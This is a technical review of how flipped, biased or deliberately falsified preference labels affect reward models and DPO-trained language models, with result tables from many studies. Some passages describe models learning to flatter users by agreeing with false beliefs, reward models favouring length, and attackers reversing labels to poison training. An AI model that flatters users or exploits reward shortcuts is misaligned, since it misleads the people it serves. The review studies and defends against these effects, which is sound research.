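In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed 10% to 50% of the 160,800 training labels in HH-RLHF, then measured the accuracy of the resulting reward models and how their chosen outputs changed. The models were trained from DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion). With 10% of the labels reversed, DeBERTa's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, but on 11% of test pairs it chose a different output than the model trained on the original labels did. Two runs on the original labels might also disagree on some pairs, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would miss a change this large.

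The average score gap halved at a flip rate of about 16% for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma 2. By the arithmetic above, the gap should halve at a flip rate of 25% or less. Gemma 2's gaps therefore shrank less than expected, perhaps because one pass through the data was too little for its scores to settle.

Wu then had another language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and used each reward model to pick the best. The reward model trained on unflipped labels scored the picks. The benefit of choosing from more responses fell as the flip rate rose, and disappeared at 50%. Yet even the reward model trained with 50% flips scored its own picks steadily higher as the number of responses grew, so a developer who monitored only those scores would have wrongly concluded that the picks were improving.

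Random flips also seem to make the reward model rely more on shortcuts such as length. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% flips. Length is easy to learn, so the model may still learn it when flips obscure subtler signs of quality.

### Newer tests

Two other projects show the same contrast between accuracy and behaviour. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) used DPO to train the 1.5-billion-parameter language model Qwen2.5 on 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons with different flip rates. They compared each resulting model with one trained on the unflipped labels. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports how often a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on Anthropic's data favoured the preferred response.

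| Test | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues: win rate against training on unflipped labels | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% | not tested |
| *Learning Where It Matters*: accuracy | 63.3% | 62.3% | 62.9% | 58.5% | 57.0% |

With 20% of labels flipped, accuracy barely changed, but the trained system was already losing more often than it won. The experiments used different models and data, so the table is only a rough comparison. Both projects also tested training methods designed for noisy labels, and some did much better than ordinary DPO.

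*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested labels that record how strong a preference is, replacing some with random ones. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a set of test pairs for reward models, fell from 84.3% with no random labels to 80.4% with a quarter random, 75.7% with half random and 72.2% with three quarters random. It was 53.2%, about the same as guessing, when every label was random. For a simple choice between two outputs, making half the labels random would mean a flip rate of 25%.

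In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) compared small and large datasets with 25% label noise. They trained ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models from two 2-billion-parameter versions of Gemma and tested them on held-out pairs from the same collection and on RewardBench.

| Version and training set | Same collection: clean, noisy | RewardBench: clean, noisy |
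|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 40,000 pairs | 68.8%, 66.0% | 64.5%, 61.1% |
| Gemma, 400,000 pairs | 72.1%, 69.5% | 68.2%, 67.3% |
| Gemma 2, 40,000 pairs | 74.5%, 71.2% | 75.7%, 67.5% |
| Gemma 2, 400,000 pairs | 76.6%, 74.5% | 77.5%, 76.4% |

On pairs from the same collection, 400,000 noisy labels were at least as good as 40,000 clean ones. This is expected if the noise consists of random reversals, because 400,000 labels with a flip rate of 25% would then carry about as much information on near-even pairs as 100,000 clean ones.

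The results on unfamiliar pairs are more worrying for developers with small datasets. With 40,000 training pairs, noise lowered Gemma 2's accuracy by only 3.3 points on pairs from the same collection but by 8.2 points on RewardBench. Most of the RewardBench loss came from reasoning questions, where accuracy fell from 75.0% to 53.0%. With 400,000 pairs, accuracy on those questions fell by less than 2 points. Results for single categories can vary considerably between training runs, and one category improved with noise for the older Gemma. Still, accuracy on familiar pairs may not show how much noise has lowered accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

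### Evidence from simulated robots

Researchers who train simulated robots can measure the harm from random errors more directly, because each task has a known reward. Christiano and colleagues (2017) allowed for such errors when fitting their reward model. If 10% of answers are random, the predicted chance of a label for A is 0.05 + 0.9P, where P is the chance the model would predict without random answers. No label then has a predicted chance below 5%, which reduces the influence of obvious mistakes. Suppose the model already scores A five points above B, and a rater picks B. That label changes the gap by an amount proportional to 0.99 in ordinary training and 0.11 with the allowance.

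The B-Pref benchmark tests methods on simulated raters. According to a summary by Gao and colleagues, these raters may depart from the known reward by choosing with Bradley-Terry probabilities, judging a clip mainly by its ending, skipping pairs in which both clips are poor, calling similar clips a tie, or making random mistakes. Gao and colleagues considered some of these behaviours unrealistic for text, since readers seldom judge an answer by its last lines.

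Experiments with simulated raters are useful only if their labels lead to results similar to those from human labels. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, using a simulated walker that had to learn to stand, walk and run. Fifty people judged each pair of clips, and the researchers used the majority's choice. The synthetic rater always chose the clip with the higher known reward. Each walker learned from 1,000 labels, in ten rounds of 100.

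The table shows average performance as a fraction of what a walker achieved when it trained directly on the known reward.

| Stage of training | Source of labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the last round of labels | People | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Up to the last round of labels | Synthetic rater | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| After the last round | People | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
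| After the last round | Synthetic rater | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

People's labels were about as useful as perfect synthetic ones until the last round, when they led to worse results, especially for standing. Random lapses are an unlikely cause. If everyone who looks carefully prefers the same clip and each person's label has a 20% chance of flipping, a majority of 50 people will almost never be wrong. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that comparisons became harder for people as the walker's movements got closer to the goal.

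In a separate test after the first round, when human and synthetic raters had judged the same clips, human labels produced better results on all three tasks. For walking, the scores were 0.87 with human labels and 0.69 with synthetic ones. A label that differs from the known reward can therefore still be helpful. Using only the pairs on which people strongly agreed did not meaningfully improve training.

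The scoring also favours the synthetic rater, because the known reward both produced its labels and measured the results. The walker that learned to "walk" from people's labels was running, with both feet off the ground at times. People may have accepted this as good walking.

### How many labels are wrong in real datasets

These experiments suggest that a flip rate of 10% is tolerable and one of 40% is very harmful, so the rate in real datasets matters. Gao and colleagues cite earlier estimates of 20% to 40%, including a finding that 19% to 37% of crowd workers' preferences were noisy on one set of chatbot conversations. These figures count labels that differ from a reference, such as experts' choices, so they can include honest differences of opinion.

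In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Cleanlab, a program that looks for labels that conflict with a classifier's confident predictions. It flagged 39% of HH-RLHF (125,334 of 321,600 samples) and 48% of SHP, another dataset of people's preferences, but only 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback and 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF.

Much of this difference may come from the form of the labels. The number of HH-RLHF samples is exactly twice the number of pairs in its training set (160,800), so Pan and colleagues probably had the classifier label each response on its own as "chosen" or "rejected". That is an unfair test, because a good response can lose to a better one that the classifier is not given. The three datasets with low rates include ratings of individual responses, which a classifier can predict from the response alone.

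Reward accuracy is also evidence against a random flip rate of 39%. At that rate, a model that always identified the better response would match only 61% of labels, even if every pair had a clear winner. The best method in *Learning Where It Matters* reached 66.8% on Anthropic's data. If the test labels are as noisy as the training labels, random flips can affect at most about a third of them, and fewer if some pairs have no clear winner. This limit does not apply to systematic errors, because a model can learn their pattern and match the wrong labels.

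The rate at which people agree is consistent with a wide range of flip rates. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers on about 63% of test examples. If every pair had a clear winner, the workers' flip rate would be 37% if the researchers never made mistakes, and about 25% if they made random mistakes as often as the workers. If everyone was careful and opinion divided 76–24 on every pair, the flip rate would be zero. Wu had 50 people on Prolific judge pairs from the same dataset, and they matched the existing labels only 56% of the time, which could be explained in the same ways.

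Shen and colleagues noticed that probabilities from reward models trained on HH-RLHF moved towards 0.5 especially quickly as labels were flipped, and suggested that the original labels might already be noisy. They also found that the two responses in an HH-RLHF pair tend to be much more alike than those in UltraFeedback, which may mean that neither response is clearly better in many of the pairs.

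Even a perfect model of people's preferences could not reliably identify individual errors on close pairs. Suppose a label is equally likely to be sound or reversed, and the true score gap is d. Luo and colleagues prove that the best possible test of whether the label was reversed will be wrong with probability 1/(1 + exp(|d|)). For the wedding-dress summaries, which have a gap of 0.8, that probability is 31%.

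With a more realistic flip rate, most labels that contradict the model will match what the rater preferred. Suppose 69% of careful raters prefer Summary A and 10% of labels flip. Then 34.8% of all labels will be for Summary B, with 27.9% from raters who preferred B and 6.9% from flipped labels for A. If a developer deleted every label for B as an error, four fifths of the deleted labels would have been accurate.

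A developer can get a better estimate of the flip rate by having many careful raters judge a random sample of pairs again. On the pairs where nearly all of them agree, the share of original labels that differ from their choice estimates the flip rate directly.

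## When errors follow a pattern

Random label flips make the learned scores noisier without favouring any particular kind of answer. A habit that many raters share biases the scores towards certain kinds of answer, and collecting more labels only measures that bias more precisely.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) divides a labelling error into the difficulty of the item, the stable tendencies of the person and momentary noise. Averaging over many labels reduces the noise. Averaging over many people reduces the effect of personal tendencies, but only if those tendencies bias their labels in different directions. When people share the same bias, new raters repeat the error, and capping the number of labels per person cannot remove it.

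### A length habit in 30% of raters

Imagine that 30% of a developer's raters always choose the longer answer, while the other 70% read carefully, and that everyone gives the same number of labels. If a careful rater picks the longer answer with probability P, its share of all labels is

0.3 + 0.7P.

When two answers are equally good, P is 0.5 and the longer one gets 65% of the labels. The Bradley-Terry model turns this into a score gap of ln(0.65/0.35), or 0.62 points, in favor of the longer answer, whereas labels from careful raters would produce no gap.

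The table shows the score gap a developer would estimate from pairs of equally good answers, with the 95% margin of error. In the middle column, the same 30% of raters choose at random instead.

| Labels | 30% of raters guess | 30% always choose the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 ± 0.39 | 0.62 ± 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 0 ± 0.12 | 0.62 ± 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 0 ± 0.04 | 0.62 ± 0.04 |

The bonus is larger when the longer answer is worse. If careful raters prefer the shorter answer 80–20, the habit moves the gap by 1.15 points in favour of the longer one. The habit can also reverse the order. If careful raters prefer the shorter answer 70–30, the longer one gets 51% of all labels and the higher score. If the 30% with the habit had guessed instead, the longer answer would have received 36% of labels, and the order would have been right.

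After training with the bonus and the penalty strength of 0.5 used in the previous section, a system that was originally equally likely to write a long or a short answer of the same quality would write the long one 78% of the time.

All of the raters with the habit pass a repeat test, while careful raters sometimes change their answers, so using the test to remove raters can make the problem worse. The rule that flags anyone with eight or fewer matches out of ten would remove about 9% of the careful raters and none of those with the habit, whose share would rise from 30% to 32%. Checking agreement between raters is no better. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn that such checks can miss any bias that comes from shared working conditions.

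### Length in human labels

Thirty per cent is an assumption, but some measurements suggest what is realistic. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that always choosing the longer answer would match 57.1% of people's labels in Chatbot Arena and 57.7% in PRISM. Those figures would result if about 15% of raters always chose the longer answer and the rest were, on average, indifferent to length. They could also come from careful raters who find longer answers more useful.

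The effect of length is smaller in some other datasets and larger in others. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which covers several languages, people preferred longer responses most often in Hindi, in 85.6% of relevance judgements.

The experiment that comes closest to isolating the effect of length is in *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). A language model wrote legal documents at three levels of quality, and practising lawyers compared them. The lawyers chose the better document in 66.9% of comparisons, but the better document was also the longer one in 99.3% of them.

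The researchers therefore asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again, with each excellent document unchanged but the weaker one rewritten by the model. The old version of the weaker document had been shorter than the excellent one, and the new version was longer by about the same amount. The excellent document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

The change would be explained if length alone decided 27% of the choices and played no part in the others, which would then have favoured the excellent document about 60% of the time in both rounds. In the original comparisons, the size of the length difference had no clear effect, which also fits a rule of choosing the longer document. However, the 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 11 to 41 points, and the researchers point out that the longer versions may have contained more useful analysis.

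Arena votes raise the same difficulty. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's chatbot arena, warns that long, confident or emoji-filled answers may win votes even when the information is no better. It describes many of these effects as tendencies of human judgement that are hard to separate from what users really like, rather than as annotation errors.

### Agreement and flattery

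People may also favour answers that agree with them. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how strongly each answer endorsed the user's claim and whether the claim deserved endorsement. They calculated how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable of the two, minus how often it was the less agreeable. The table gives this difference in percentage points.

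| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Agreeing with a correct claim is usually helpful, so the middle column isn't evidence of error. The last column is more worrying for Chatbot Arena, where voters clearly preferred answers that endorsed bad moral judgements. Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred answers that didn't. Several of the researchers also helped build Community Alignment, but it still had the smallest overall gap when two other language models were used as graders. The researchers suggest that differences in the raters and their tasks may explain part of the difference between the datasets. They also warn that a dataset full of valid claims could teach a model that agreement is good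 in general.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when such a preference enters the reward. They consider a user who states a false belief, and compare answers that agree with answers that correct it. The log-odds for each pair are ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is the chance that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If the Bradley-Terry model can reproduce raters' preferences exactly, agreeing answers get the higher average score whenever the average of these log-odds is above zero. The proof assumes unlimited labels, so a larger dataset would not remove the effect. Mild training on that reward then makes the system agree more often.

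Because the average depends on how strong each preference is, the reward can favour correction even when raters prefer the agreeing answer in most comparisons. If they prefer it 60–40 on nine pairs but reject it 99–1 on a tenth, the average log-odds is −0.09, which slightly favours correction.

Shapira and colleagues measured how common the problem is by generating 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many questions and scoring them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. As the number of answers to choose from grew, picking the highest-scoring one produced more agreement on those questions and less on the rest. The experiment does not establish that raters caused the bias, since a reward model may also fail to recognise a factual mistake.

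*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) gives another reason not to attribute every error to raters. People chose flattering answers about half the time, while language models used as judges did so about 75–85% of the time. Reward models also favoured jargon and vague statements much more than people did.

### Errors that depend on the pair

Raters can make more mistakes when the options are closer in quality. The 12 lawyers originally chose the excellent document over the weakest one 74.4% of the time, but over the middle one only 64.2% of the time. Similarly, in *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), people who sorted photographs by visibility mostly confused neighbouring categories. The expert who supplied the reference labels changed 54% of them three months later. Among the photographs that the expert gave a visibility category both times, only 6% moved by more than one category.

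Errors can do more harm when they are concentrated than when the same number are spread evenly. If 30% of labels are flipped, spread evenly over all pairs, most labels on every kind of pair are still right. If all the flips fall on the half of the pairs with the longest answers, 60% of the labels there are wrong, and the reward model will learn the opposite of what people want for those pairs.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested flips of this kind in *When Human Preferences Flip*. Their model is the one for random flips, except that the flip rate, εₓ, depends on the pair. They calculate εₓ with a logistic formula from the answers' lengths, how predictable the text is to a language model, and the scores implied by the system being trained. For each feature, the formula uses the pair's average and the difference between the two answers.

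The researchers simulated the errors by flipping every label whose εₓ was above 0.8, and adjusted the formula until it flipped the desired share. They used UltraFeedback and HH_Golden, a dataset related to Anthropic's in which the better and worse answers are much further apart. The table shows results for a one-billion-parameter language model trained with ordinary DPO. The win rate compares its answers with those of the system before DPO, using another language model as the judge.

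| Dataset and measure | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback: accuracy | 68.2% | 61.8% | 58.6% | 55.4% | 51.9% |
| UltraFeedback: win rate | 67.0% | 60.1% | 56.4% | 64.7% | 64.4% |
| HH_Golden: accuracy | 98.9% | 93.5% | 83.5% | 73.3% | 58.6% |
| HH_Golden: win rate | 87.0% | 34.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 26.9% |

With 40% of the labels flipped, accuracy on UltraFeedback was close to chance. Four other methods, three of them designed for noisy labels, ended with accuracy between 48% and 54%. On HH_Golden, flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 5 points, but the trained system went from usually beating the original to usually losing to it.

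The UltraFeedback win rate is harder to explain, since it recovered as the errors increased. The first UltraFeedback column is not a clean baseline, because the researchers used the full dataset there but removed close pairs before adding flips for the other columns. The table also has no matching runs with random flips. Shen and colleagues' reward models kept at least 93% of their best accuracy on UltraFeedback after 30% random flips, compared with 81% here, but their study used different models and training methods.

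*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) directly compared random and patterned errors on a different task, training a classifier on labels from a language model. At an error rate of 3.5%, random errors lowered accuracy by an estimated 0.1 points, while errors that swapped easily confused options lowered it by 1.3 points.

### How wrong a model of the rater can be

A developer who fits the Bradley-Terry model to raters who habitually favor longer outputs is using the wrong model of those raters. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) examine how much such a mistake can distort the inferred reward. They study learners that infer what a person wants from demonstrations of the person acting, rather than from choices between two outputs.

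Their first result is that when actions can vary continuously, a tiny difference between the assumed and the real person can produce a very large error in the reward. The squared error can exceed half its maximum, even if the data contain exactly the actions the real person was most likely to take.

In a simplified version of their example, someone turns a dial to a point between 0 and 1, and the learner infers which end the person likes. The person likes the low end but is oddly drawn to a tiny interval around 0.9. The interval is so narrow that the quirk barely affects the person's behaviour overall, but the only recorded action falls inside it. The dial stops at 0.9, so the learner wrongly concludes that the person likes the high end.

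The second result limits the damage when behaviour responds smoothly to the reward. The condition, called strong log-concavity, requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards by at least some amount c as the reward's parameters change. Roughly, an action that has become less attractive as the reward changes cannot become attractive again as the change continues. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D,

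where D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the real person's choice probabilities are from the assumed ones.

Which case applies depends on where the person departs from the model and how abruptly. The bad case arises only if the person's quirks affect exactly the recorded actions and appear suddenly at certain rewards. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, though they also found a simple navigation problem that violates the smoothness condition. The reward error grew gradually with the error in the model, both in their simulations of short-sighted players and players with false beliefs about a game, and when they used the play of ten real people.

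The argument behind the bound also works for preference labels when the assumed model is Bradley-Terry and labels are unlimited. In that case, c is the smallest value of P(1 − P) over the pairs in question, which is 0.197 if no score gap is larger than 1. For equally good answers and the 30% length habit, D is 0.046, so the error in the gap can be at most 0.68. The actual error is 0.62, so a bounded error can still be large enough to change what the system writes. The bound is weaker when larger score gaps are possible, and rises to 3.7 if gaps can reach 5.

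### Deliberately false labels

Labels given for a common purpose all push the reward the same way. If careful raters do not care about some feature of the answers, about half of 10,000 random flips will favour it and half will count against it, typically leaving a net push of about 100 labels. A coordinated group could match that with 100 labels. By contrast, the contractor who described picking the worst output was not promoting anything in particular, so those labels would mostly have weakened the signal.

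A rater's share of the labels limits how far they can shift the scores. When labels on a kind of pair are evenly split, a rater who gives 1% of them can move the score gap by at most 0.02, and one who gives 10% can move it by at most 0.20. The limit has to hold for each subject, not just for the dataset as a whole. Assigning pairs at random helps because it prevents raters from concentrating on one subject.

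Theoretical guarantees depend on the same share. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) assumes an attacker can change a fraction ε of the data in any way. If the data cover all the relevant situations well, the error grows at most in proportion to √ε, so reducing the attacker's share from 4% to 1% halves the bound on the error.

Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, analyse a system that keeps learning as labels arrive. Their limit on the total reward lost over K rounds has two parts, one that grows with √K even if everyone is honest and one proportional to the total corruption. As K grows, the first part's average per round shrinks toward zero. The second's does too if the attack stops, but not if the attacker keeps supplying the same share of the labels.

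In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) offer a guarantee that holds whichever labels the attacker reverses. The developer sets a maximum number of false labels, K, and the method removes or reduces the influence of the K labels that could do the most harm. The resulting system stays within a calculable distance of one trained on honest labels. That distance includes the effects of losing good labels and of any false ones that remain.

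The proof covers only a simple class of models and assumes that training stays within a limited region. It doesn't hold if more than K labels are false, and setting K too high wastes good labels. In severe tests with 30% of labels reversed, compared with similar training without the defence, the best version reduced the distance from the honest system by 88% under one attack but by only 9% under another.

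### When the pattern is a real preference

The 30% who choose longer answers could instead be people who have read both and like more detail. The labels and the bonus of 0.62 would be the same as before, but none of the labels would be wrong. On the pair where the other raters prefer the shorter answer 70–30, the reward model would still rank the longer one first. The ranking correctly reflects everyone's choices, but it goes against the preference of most of the other raters.

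A single reward also loses information about how strongly people feel. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) explains that when raters differ, the Bradley-Terry model ranks outputs by how often each beats the others, which is known as the Borda rule. It does not learn the average of the raters' scores, even from unlimited data. If 60% of people score A two points above B and 40% score B six points above A, the average favours B by 1.2 points. But A gets 53% of the labels, because a rater can choose B only once per comparison, however much they prefer it. The average is meaningful only if one person's points are comparable with another's. The researchers propose using response times as a sign of how strong a preference is, since people tend to decide faster when they have a clear favourite.

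Sometimes no set of scores can represent a group's preferences. Suppose a third of people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a circle, and the Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers the same score. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that such circles become almost certain as the number of raters grows, if preferences can take any form. Real preferences are more alike, so circles may be rarer in practice.

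Raters also cannot express a preference that none of the answers satisfies. Before collecting Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, who chose among answers written to reflect different values. People within each country differed widely, but the English answers of 21 language models covered only 41% of their preferences. The models' answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and on average only 15% of sets of four answers included one that reflected traditional values. Asking a single model to write four answers with diverse values raised this share to 60%. More varied answers let raters show where they differ, but a single reward will still reflect one compromise unless the model has some information about who is asking.

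## Removing, correcting or adding labels

A developer who can afford 12,000 more labels could collect 12,000 new pairs with one label each, or 4,000 pairs with labels from three raters each. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) uses these two options as baselines in its experiments on labelling budgets. The developer could also spend part of the money on testing the raters, or use software to delete or reverse suspicious labels after collection.

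### Several raters for each pair

Suppose every pair has a clear winner, each label has a 20% chance of being wrong, and raters make their mistakes independently. With three raters per pair, all three are wrong on 0.8% of pairs (0.2³) and exactly two are wrong on 9.6% (3 × 0.2² × 0.8), so the majority is wrong on 10.4%. With five raters, this falls to 5.8%.

Taking the majority vote of three raters roughly halves the error rate but triples the cost of labelling each pair. By the earlier rule, a label with flip rate ε carries about as much information as (1 − 2ε)² careful labels. At a flip rate of 20%, 12,000 single labels on new pairs are worth about 12,000 × 0.36 = 4,320 careful labels. If the same 12,000 labels are used for majority votes on 4,000 pairs, the error rate falls to 10.4%, but the votes are worth about 2,510 careful labels.

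| Flip rate | Majority of three wrong | Value of 12,000 pairs with one label | Value of 4,000 pairs with three labels | Break-even cost of preparing a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 7,680 | 3,560 | 4.1 labels |
| 20% | 10.4% | 4,320 | 2,510 | 1.7 labels |
| 30% | 21.6% | 1,920 | 1,290 | 1.0 label |
| 40% | 35.2% | 480 | 350 | 0.7 labels |

If new pairs cost nothing to prepare, labeling more pairs once each is better than having three raters label each pair, whatever the flip rate. The last column shows how expensive preparation has to be before using three raters is better. A chatbot can write two answers for almost nothing, so single labels are usually better for training data. Using several raters per pair makes more sense when experts have to write the prompts, when only a few suitable pairs exist, or when the developer needs a small and reliable test set.

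Theory for classifiers supports the same conclusion. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) shows that the total number of labels grows with 1/(1 − 2ε)² under both approaches, with majority voting slightly worse. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan and Lipton, 2017) proves that labelling many examples once is better than labelling fewer examples repeatedly when workers' quality is above a threshold. Its method can also estimate a worker's quality from single labels, by checking how often the worker disagrees with the current model.

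OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project usually collected only one label per comparison, to cover more comparisons. Where enough raters had labelled the same comparison, taking the majority vote of three increased agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If the researchers had always been right and the raters' mistakes had been independent, agreement would have reached 81%. The raters probably shared some mistakes, and the researchers often disagreed among themselves, which limited the agreement possible.

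Majority voting also hides how divided the raters were. If 69% of careful raters prefer A, the majority of three will choose A 77% of the time, and the majority of five 82%. A reward model trained on the majority votes will exaggerate the preference, and adding raters makes this worse. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) predicts the same loss of calibration and favours training on every individual label. But *Quantity vs Quality* (2022) found that neural networks trained on majority votes did better than networks trained on the same labels kept separate. The two results may be compatible, because voting can help a model pick the more likely label while making its probabilities less accurate.

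Majority voting can also amplify a bias that some raters share. Suppose two answers are equally good, and 30% of raters always choose the longer one while the rest choose at random. The longer answer then gets 65% of single labels but wins 72% of three-person votes.

### Testing raters instead

Suppose 30% of the labels come from people who always guess, and everyone else is careful. The developer uses a tenth of the 12,000 labels for test questions, which identify every guesser and no one else.

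| Use of the budget | Value in careful labels |
|---|---|
| 12,000 pairs with one label | 5,880 |
| 4,000 pairs with three labels | 3,090 |
| 1,200 test questions, then discard the guessers' labels | 7,560 |
| 1,200 test questions, then replace the guessers before they start | 10,800 |

Testing raters is the best use of this budget, especially if it happens early, but the advantage depends on how many guessers there are. If tests use a share s of the labels and guessers give a share g, testing raters and discarding the guessers' labels leaves (1 − s)(1 − g) of the original value, while doing nothing leaves (1 − g)². Testing therefore helps only if s is smaller than g. If 10% of labels came from guessers, these tests would leave the same value as doing nothing, and any false exclusions would leave less.

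The calculation also assumes that carelessness is concentrated in certain annotators. If everyone guessed on 30% of the pairs, the overall flip rate would be the same, but removing annotators would not lower it. The developer's money would be better spent on shorter sessions or clearer instructions.

### How many judgements a comparison needs

A developer who tries one of these measures has to find out whether it improved the trained system. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a simple formula for comparing two systems. If people prefer one of them with probability 1/2 + margin, the number of judgements needed is about

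n = 2.63 / margin².

This gives a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, not counting ties. In Lee's example, a chatbot wins 56% of the time, so the margin is 0.06 and the comparison takes about 731 judgements. If 56% is the rate among careful raters and 20% of labels flip, the margin shrinks to 0.036 and the number of judgements rises to about 2,030.

With the 380 careful labels estimated earlier, a 55–45 split has only about a 50% chance of producing a significant result. Raising that chance to 90% requires about 1,050 careful labels, or 2,900 if 20% of the labels are flipped.

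Lee examined 34 pairs of chatbots that had each received at least 200 decisive votes in Chatbot Arena. The median margin was 0.32, which takes only 26 votes to detect. But six pairs had margins of 0.10 or less, and the typical one of these needed about 506 votes. Close contests were more common in an arena for computer code, where 41% of comparisons had margins that small.

Lee suggests estimating the margin with a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements, but a pilot that small gives only a rough estimate. With 50 judgements, a 56% win rate has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the two systems could easily be equally good. Lee also recommends carefully chosen prompts for close comparisons, because people's preferences varied less from prompt to prompt on MT-Bench, a fixed set of questions, than in the Arena. But the median margin was slightly smaller on MT-Bench, at 0.285, so the advantage of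 using such prompts is uncertain.

The formula shows that quality checks are hard to test. If a check produces a system that people prefer 53% of the time, confirming the improvement will take about 2,900 judgements. This does not mean that every training pair needs hundreds of labels, since a reward model combines evidence from thousands of pairs.

### Dropping uncertain or disputed labels

OpenAI's summarisation project tested whether uncertain labels were worth keeping. Raters marked how confident they were in each label. The researchers then set a confidence threshold for each rater, above which the rater's labels should agree with the researchers' own 80% of the time. Labels below the threshold were less useful for training, but dropping them generally made the reward model less accurate.

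This is unsurprising if the uncertain labels were right more often than wrong. Among 100 labels that are right 60% of the time, the correct ones outnumber the mistakes by 20, and deleting all 100 loses that evidence.

A more recent test had mixed results. Huang and colleagues removed the MultiPref pairs that raters had been least confident about and trained a chatbot on the rest. Its win rate against an older GPT-4 model rose from 43.7% to 45.2% on the Arena-Hard benchmark but fell from 39.5% to 38.7% on AlpacaEval 2.

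Other projects discard pairs on which raters disagree. *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed 15% of its samples because the raters, a small group of PhD students, could not reach a consensus. It removed another 23% because the written criteria for judging them were too vague or too specific. Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.701. It is reasonable to remove a pair whose criterion is faulty, since raters cannot apply that criterion properly, but removing pairs because people disagree can delete the information the developer needs about people's tastes.

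Keeping only the pairs on which all raters agree also makes the data look better than it is. Suppose three careful raters judge 100 pairs. People in general agree on 50 of the pairs and split 70–30 on the other 50. The developer keeps only the pairs on which all three raters agree.

| | All pairs | Unanimous pairs only |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 100 | about 68 |
| Agreement between two of the original raters | 79% | 100% |
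| Accuracy of a model that always picks the more popular answer | 85% | 98% |
| Share of labels for the less popular answer on divided pairs | 30% | 7% |

The raters and the model are the same in both columns, so accuracy rises by 13 points only because the filtered test excludes most of the hard cases. A reward model trained on the filtered pairs would also learn that 93% of people prefer the popular answer on the remaining divided pairs, when the true figure is 70%. To avoid this, a developer can keep a random sample of pairs with all their labels for testing, and report accuracy separately for pairs that divide people.

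### Comparing thirteen ways to clean pairs

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) used a benchmark called PrefCleanBench to compare 13 automatic methods of cleaning preference data. Some methods use a language model to check each label, some use reward models, and others use features such as prompt complexity. Yeh and Li cleaned four datasets, trained a chatbot on each version with DPO, and scored its answers with a separate reward model.

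The most successful method used a committee of six public reward models. It flagged a pair if more than half of the models scored the rejected answer higher than the chosen one. The table shows the average score after removing the flagged pairs or reversing their labels. The last column is for a method that keeps the 6,000 most complex prompts without using the labels.

| Dataset | No cleaning | Remove flagged pairs | Reverse flagged labels | Keep complex prompts |
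|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 | 6.72 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 | 4.00 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 | 7.03 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 | 6.52 |

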